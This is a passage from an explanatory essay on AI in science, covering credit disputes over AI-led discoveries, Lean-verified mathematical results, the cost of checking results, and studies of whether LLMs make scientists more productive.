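Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding was not new. The Copenhagen team had been studying the same system and had shared its unpublished research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Mestre's claim that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The dispute was still going on in October, when Hunt (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

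Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

If the reply is correct, two groups found the same pattern independently. This makes the pattern more credible but weakens the claim that the agents saw something human experts had missed. Anthropic still published first, so "previously undescribed" remains true of the published record. The reply does not address Mestre's suspicion about guidance. A brief can steer a search considerably without naming the answer, and Anthropic's scientists sent the agents to a promising place by choosing reverse transcriptases, a family known to occur with partner genes and unusual RNAs. The full brief and the session transcripts would be better evidence of how much the agents were guided than statements from either side.

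### Who made the discovery?

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like a microscope, and that critics find this at odds with how science works, since new knowledge usually comes from many people and tools. A widely shared post by a biologist, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, argued that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part.

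The post has a point about where the difficulty lies. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats long before anyone knew what they were for, and turning them into a tool took years of experiments. But those biologists still get credit for noticing the repeats, and the agents did notice something their instructions had not described. Calling this easy also seems a little unfair when the material is 1.9 billion protein clusters.

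Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a discoverer. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject a view they call cognitivist, which holds that a discoverer needs abilities such as understanding a field or reflecting on one's own thinking, and that AI systems lack them. They argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, whatever goes on inside the discoverer. On their account, an AI system could be a discoverer, but the credit depends on what people now know that they did not know before. For ART, that is the existence of a pattern, which the Copenhagen team says it already knew about.

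The preprint's title credits autonomous AI agents with the discovery, but its listed authors are six people at Anthropic. They will have to correct the claim if it turns out to be wrong.

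## Why are verified results so much more common in mathematics?

A computer can often check within hours whether a mathematical proof is correct, whereas biologists may need years to find out what ART does. This is probably the main reason theorem proving has advanced so quickly. Reddy and Shojaee's survey and others from the same period listed it mostly as a prospect, but since autumn 2026 it has been the best-supported use of generative models in science.

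### One year of results

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing answers on the internet, as Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. In February 2026 mathematicians ran First Proof, a test on ten research-level problems, and Scientific American called the results lukewarm.

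On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI presents 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

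One of the results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function inside a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers at the strip's edges. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

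*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before early December. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Developers presumably try harder on famous problems, so the success rate on ordinary ones is probably lower than 32%. The rate in OpenAI's October release was about 9%.

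### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A second OpenAI release, on 26 October, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of the theory of computing. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of values for yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its given value. Trying all the settings of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, faster methods could exist, but all of them would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

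Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a less important factor, it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The quantity that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and C set to 1, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables, where the algorithm is no better than trying everything. It reaches 0.5 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow accordingly expects that the algorithm will never beat the 3-SAT programs that people already use.

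Anthropic published its own refutation soon after OpenAI's, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

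P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. It bears on theorem proving because a formal proof is easy to check. If P equalled NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem, provided the proof was not too long. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that as recently as 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would find proofs within five years without needing P to equal NP.

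### What Lean checks

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A proof in Lean can use Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems, and a program called the kernel checks each step in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

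A model can therefore work by trial and error. It writes a proof, Lean accepts it or reports where it fails, and the model repairs that part or starts again. Even if 999 out of 1,000 attempts fail, nobody has to read the failures.

OpenAI's October papers only partly fit this description, because they were ordinary mathematical papers and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues". The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

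Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. The whole numbers in the Lean version include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it cannot be proved. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

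Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Buzzard has no reason to think that the other statements are wrong, but wrote in November that nobody had checked them systematically.

The difficulty of this check depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. The statement of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so an expert can read it in minutes. But the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone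 who had checked those definitions carefully.

Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it. Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel has had at least one soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof. These problems are much smaller than the gap between showing that a treatment works in a cell culture and showing that it works in a patient.

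Some mathematics is also awkward to write in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow calls it "painfully obviously true" that a computer can quickly carry out some simple operations on strings of bits. Proving this step in Lean is very complicated because the proof has to refer to a precise model of a computer. A proof may therefore lack Lean code because its subject is hard to formalize, rather than because the proof is weak.

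### The cost of finding one correct result

If the check is certain, the expected cost of one correct result is

(cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / p

where p is the share of attempts that are right. Even a small p is affordable when both costs are low. A noisy test adds a second expense, because it rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates at $10 each, and 1% of them are right. Checking a proof costs $50, mostly for translating it into Lean. A laboratory test costs $5,000, detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. Those error rates are the ones used earlier for machine-generated hypotheses. The laboratory repeats every positive test once. The dollar amounts are invented.

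| | Proofs | Laboratory hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 candidates | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking each one | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Repeating the positives | Not needed | $287,500 |
| Right results kept | 10 | 6.4 |
| Wrong results kept | 0 | 2.5 |
| Cost per right result | $6,000 | About $828,000 |

A cheaper generator would hardly help the laboratory, since a right result would still cost about $826,000 even if the candidates were free. Raising the share of candidates that are right from 1% to 10% would cut that cost to about $88,000.

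Repeated attempts in the laboratory, like repeated analyses, make a false success more likely. Repeated attempts at a proof add expense but not this risk, as long as the proof checker is reliable.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results, excluding the Lean translations and people's time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Some results cost far more. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. That result took 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit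 controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

### Program search and theoretical physics

Some mathematical results can be checked quickly and with certainty without a proof language. In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which an LLM writes short programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best go back into the prompt for the next round. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. A computer can quickly check this result by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

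AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, edits longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Program search is more limited than theorem proving because a good example rarely settles the whole question. For example, finding a cap set of 512 points does not rule out a larger one.

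Calculations in theoretical physics can be checked in principle, but usually only by another expert. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and that physicists at Harvard and Cambridge verified it. *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), by Chandra and colleagues, is a more systematic test, with 50 unpublished research calculations that have well-defined answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day.

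The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. With a record like that, a physicist might reasonably check only the calculations that matter most. But somebody had already posed these problems precisely and solved them, and even when a calculation is correct, only an experiment can settle whether the theory behind it describes nature.

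### Credit for earlier work

Lean does not check whether a result is new or who had the idea. The Erdős solutions of 2025 were correct, so they would have passed Lean's check.

The Navier–Stokes result has caused the sharpest dispute. Scientific American traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw how one neglected part of the equations might be enough to make them break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took this up with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models, and by 15 August they had proved blow-up for the simpler, frictionless Euler equations. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, and it announced its proof a week later. Axios reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished work overshadowed the announcement. As with the Copenhagen complaint about ART, the correctness of the result does not settle who deserves credit.

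The October papers also depend on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. In November 2026, a panel of experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. However, the panel wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

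Human mathematicians build on each other's work too, so this is not a reason to deny that the models contributed, but it does make the size of their contribution hard to measure. Epoch AI's *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a solution as AI's only if AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. Epoch AI excluded one case because one of the solution's authors thought it practically impossible to separate the human and machine reasoning. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it will undercount joint work.

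### Correct proofs that few people understand

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages and published the formal proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all those lines, but mathematicians can safely use the theorem because Lean has checked the proof. Many earlier results that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally.

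People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying every step of a difficult proof, but when asked by an adviser for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing." Fortnow also notes that human mathematicians often write badly too, and that better versions tend to come later.

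The ideas in a proof are often more valuable than the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. It seems to me that mathematics has usually become useful in this way, though a model that can find a proof may also be able to apply the ideas in it.

 

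Formal proofs could help people understand if mathematicians organise them well. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data", and OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This work went quickly for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote proofs that aimed at simplicity, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simpler proof a month after the announcements.

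## Do scientists who use these models do more or better science?

Lean can check a proof, but no similar tool can measure whether a scientist achieves more with a model, because that depends on what the same person would have done without it. Scientists who take up new tools early are often ambitious, well funded or already productive, so they would probably publish more than their colleagues anyway. Papers are easy to count, but a count gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. The value of a finding may also take ten years to become clear, and by then the model that helped with it will be obsolete.

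*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists five measures of research productivity that do not move together. Papers per researcher have risen sharply, AI-assisted work gets a growing share of citations, and experiments on writing and coding tasks show gains, mostly for less skilled workers. The paper reports no similar rise in novelty or breakthroughs. But the studies it cites on novelty and breakthroughs date from 2011, 2020 and 2023, so they mostly describe science before LLMs and are poor evidence that LLMs have not helped.

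### What scientists report

In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The report combines a survey of 637 scientists with a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as protein-structure predictors. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

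Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of people who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours, but the 46% could include people who lose most of the benefit.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. This limits how much time AI can save. If a project takes 40 weeks of desk work and 60 weeks of lab work, halving the desk work would shorten it from 100 weeks to 80, and it would still take 60 weeks if AI did all the desk work instantly.

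Another 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which is not obviously good or bad. If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and 10% of them are true, it will test about two true ones whether its list has 30 entries or 300. The longer list helps only if the laboratory can pick better candidates from it. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most reported broader research agendas.

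The team recruited the scientists, all in the US and UK, through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the report's authors work for Google, which sells Gemini. To their credit, they published unfavourable results, including the backlog and the pull towards safe projects. The larger problem is that the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate. In a randomised trial that the evaluation group METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time, but the trial shows that people's own estimates can be badly wrong.

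OpenAI's survey has the same weakness. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The team also surveyed 251 of these scientists, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026, in Chinese). The respondents estimated that ChatGPT made them nearly twice as fast at research tasks, about 45% said that checking or correcting its answers limited its value, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Everyone in the sample had signed up to use ChatGPT, and all three researchers work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor.

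Usage logs don't rely on memory, but they record only what people asked for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, but somebody would have to follow the projects afterwards to find out whether the sessions led to better research.

### More papers after adopting an LLM

Publication records are less likely than surveys to give a flattering picture, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. However, a paper seldom reveals whether its authors used a model. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose model use. Researchers therefore infer use from the text.

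In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first flagged abstract onwards, and compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar scientists who had no flagged abstracts.

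LLM adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the archive) and smaller for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (23.7% to 46.2%). One would expect this pattern if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues state that the study does not establish that adoption caused the increase, and note that researchers' productivity might affect when they adopt LLMs.

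Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that it necessarily does. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 30% chance of being flagged (p = 0.3), the chance of at least one flag is 30% in a month with one paper and 66% in a month with three, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The month before it, the reference point, contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. For a scientist who posts μ papers a month on average, with Poisson variation, the expected output in that month is μ(1 − p). A scientist who averages one paper a month would appear to go from 0.7 papers to 1.0, a rise of 43%, even if the flags were random and the model had no effect.

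Renault and colleagues rebuilt the study from arXiv records and then replaced the detector with flags that could not possibly measure an effect of LLMs. Converted from logarithms, the average rises after "adoption" were:

| How the scientist becomes an "adopter" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by an LLM detector, as in the original | 43% |
| First abstract containing a common word ("data", "paper" or "find") | 45% |
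| First abstract flagged at random | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector, with the study moved to 2020–22, before ChatGPT | 12% |

Using the word "data" does not make a scientist more productive, so the method would have produced a large rise whatever LLMs did. Renault and colleagues do not claim that LLMs have no effect on output. Subtracting the placebo figures from the original would not give the true effect, because the size of the bias depends on how often papers are flagged. The arXiv figure should carry very little weight, and the bioRxiv and SSRN figures come from the same method.

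In a later study, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, revised October 2026), the Basel economists Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch counted peer-reviewed articles, which is an improvement on counting preprints. They followed 107,418 social scientists from 2019 to 2025. They classed researchers as AI-assisted writers if words typical of LLMs became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with researchers who had similar records before it. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other reasonable choices of method put the 2025 figure between 52% and 88%.

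The tools probably caused some of this rise, since it grew as they improved and was largest for early-career researchers and for those whose first language is very different from English. But matching researchers on past output cannot account for every difference between them. A researcher with four nearly finished papers in 2023 had more reason to try ChatGPT than one who was just starting a project, and would have published more anyway. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) similarly concludes that nobody has yet established how much of the association in such studies is causal.

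The same doubt applies to economics working papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compares papers by the same economist and reports that those disclosing AI use are 5.35 pages longer and 6.6 percentage points more likely to credit a research assistant. AI may let economists take on larger projects, or economists may use AI when a project is already large. Papers whose prose merely resembles AI writing show no such increase in research assistants, so the two ways of identifying AI use can give quite different results.

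Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on arXiv's mathematics list from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. To allow for growth across arXiv, they compared mathematics with a weighted mixture of other archives that had tracked it closely up to the end of 2025, and found it 11.9% above the mixture. Physicists and computer scientists use LLMs too, so the 11.9% measures only the growth of mathematics relative to other fields, and AI's total effect on volume could be larger. The share of authors posting at least ten papers in those eight months also rose, from 0.21% to 0.49%. Nee and colleagues treat these figures as measures of information flow, not of knowledge value, which depends on whether the papers are correct, new and useful to others.

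### Are the extra papers any good?

Kusumegi and colleagues compared how writing complexity relates to quality in papers with and without signs of LLM help. They scored each abstract for complexity using sentence length and syllables per word, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM help, but a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 followed the same pattern.

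This result does not depend on estimating when scientists adopted LLMs, so the objection of Renault and colleagues does not affect it. It means that editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. It does not mean that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, because the comparison is between papers with more and less complex prose within each group. Kusumegi and colleagues go further and describe an influx of polished but weak manuscripts. That may be happening, but those weak papers might have been written anyway, in plainer language.

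Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average rank of the journals in which AI-assisted writers published improved by about 1%, though not under every specification. In a typical year, a researcher's best-placed article appeared in a journal ranked about 5% higher and the worst-placed in one ranked about 3% lower. Publishing more papers would by itself produce much of that spread, and only the improvement at the top remained after adjusting for the number of papers. These researchers published many more articles without a drop in average journal rank, which is decent evidence that the extra papers are not all rubbish. But journal rank only measures where an article appeared, and the audits of published papers found plenty of errors in leading venues.

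### More citations, narrower topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise natural-science papers that use AI methods and ran it over 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI. Its F1 score against experts' labels was 0.875 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

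Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also came to lead projects 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues write that they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. One problem, similar to that in the arXiv study, is that their analysis of careers counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI scientist. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of qualifying and one with 30 papers a 20% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented among AI users even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike, which addresses part of the problem but not differences that emerged later.

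They also found that AI papers, taken together, cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers. They represented each paper's subject as a list of 768 numbers and measured how wide a region a batch of papers covers. The region was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers work on similar topics without building on each other's results. The best explanation they found was the availability of data, since AI papers cluster where data are plentiful.

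Hao and colleagues summarise this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, which seems to me stronger than the evidence supports. They compared AI papers, which made up less than 1% of the total, with other papers. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might well cover a narrower range of topics than papers chosen without regard to method. Showing that science had narrowed would require evidence that researchers left other topics to do AI work. The warning about data is still sensible, because a question with little data is a poor target for machine learning, however important it is.

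Most of those papers also used older, predictive AI such as image classifiers. Hao and colleagues call their results for the generative period, from 2023, preliminary. Other evidence on breadth conflicts:

- Kusumegi and colleagues compared readers who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after Bing added a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. Bing's readers opened books 26.3% more often afterwards, and somewhat newer papers.
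- *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novelty as well as more citations, especially where researchers adapt AI to their field and do not merely import a ready-made tool.
- Bao and colleagues, in an analysis of 39 million papers, found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT appeared and that ideas narrowed.

These results can all be true, because one measures what people read, another how unusual individual papers are, and the third what a whole literature contains. None comes from a randomised comparison. The Bing study is the closest to one, because readers did not choose when the chatbot became available.

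### The working paper that MIT disowned

For a few months there seemed to be a much better study, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted in November 2024. According to the paper, a large US company gave 1,018 of its scientists a generative model for designing materials. It did so in waves whose order was random, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Scientists with the model supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

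This was the kind of study the field lacked, with a random rollout in a real laboratory and outcomes further downstream than the number of papers published. Prominent economists praised it and newspapers reported on it. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay published the same month, linked to it in the introduction.

Two MIT economists who had supported the work raised concerns after a computer scientist with experience in materials questioned it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from arXiv. The university cited privacy rules and did not publish the findings of its internal review, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong.

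The paper did not name the company, and its data were private, so readers could not check that the rollout had happened as described. The numbers also looked remarkably clean. Readers who knew of the dispute over whether the A-Lab made even one new material might have wondered how a company could count hundreds of them. After MIT's announcement, claims that rest on the 44% figure have lost their support, and the figure is best ignored where it appears in reviews from late 2024 or early 2025. The announcement is not evidence that such tools fail to help scientists.

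### The few randomised trials

Hardly any genuine trials seem to have taken the paper's place. In the largest recent one, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues took 31,020 preprints in 150 fields, all posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024, and randomly chose half. They emailed those papers' authors a private link to an LLM's comments, which included a critique, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors were not contacted.

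In the following month, the papers with comments averaged 0.044 new versions and the others 0.039. This is a 12.55% increase, as Wang and colleagues report, but it amounts to about 75 extra revisions among 15,542 papers. Many recipients probably never opened the link, so the effect on people who read the comments could be much larger. Some authors may also have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper. Among authors who had shown little sign of LLM use before the trial, those who received comments used LLMs slightly more in their writing over the next year.

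The effect was statistically significant for authors outside English-speaking countries and for less established authors, but not for the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI feedback may reduce the disadvantages these authors face. I think this is a reasonable guess, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the effect differs between them. The trial did not measure whether the revised papers were better.

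Other trials also do not show whether scientists who use these models do more or better science. The ICLR experiment on reviewers tested feedback on reviews, not research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang measured the quality of finished research, but they randomly assigned ideas rather than the use of a model. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) draws on trials of coding assistants, software that writes up doctors' consultations, and clinical decision support. Coding is part of research, but scientists often do not know what the answer should be, whereas programmers usually know what their program should do.

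Smaller studies of research tend to lack a proper comparison. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve researchers worked with AI for 100 minutes, and no group worked without it. *Dr. Claw* (2026) describes a test of a research assistant on seven doctoral researchers, who reported from memory how long similar work had taken them without it. Both papers acknowledge these limits, and both studies could detect only a very large effect.

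A trial lasting a few months would also miss effects on what scientists learn. Castellacci and colleagues point out that doctoral students become competent partly by writing bad drafts and fixing their own code. They describe two preregistered experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without an LLM. Both groups learned the same amount on average, but participants who had the model produce solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. The participants chose how to use the model, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been stronger learners already. If the way they used the model did cause the difference, a student who relies on it for solutions could publish more during a doctorate but finish as a weaker scientist, and a count of papers would not show this.
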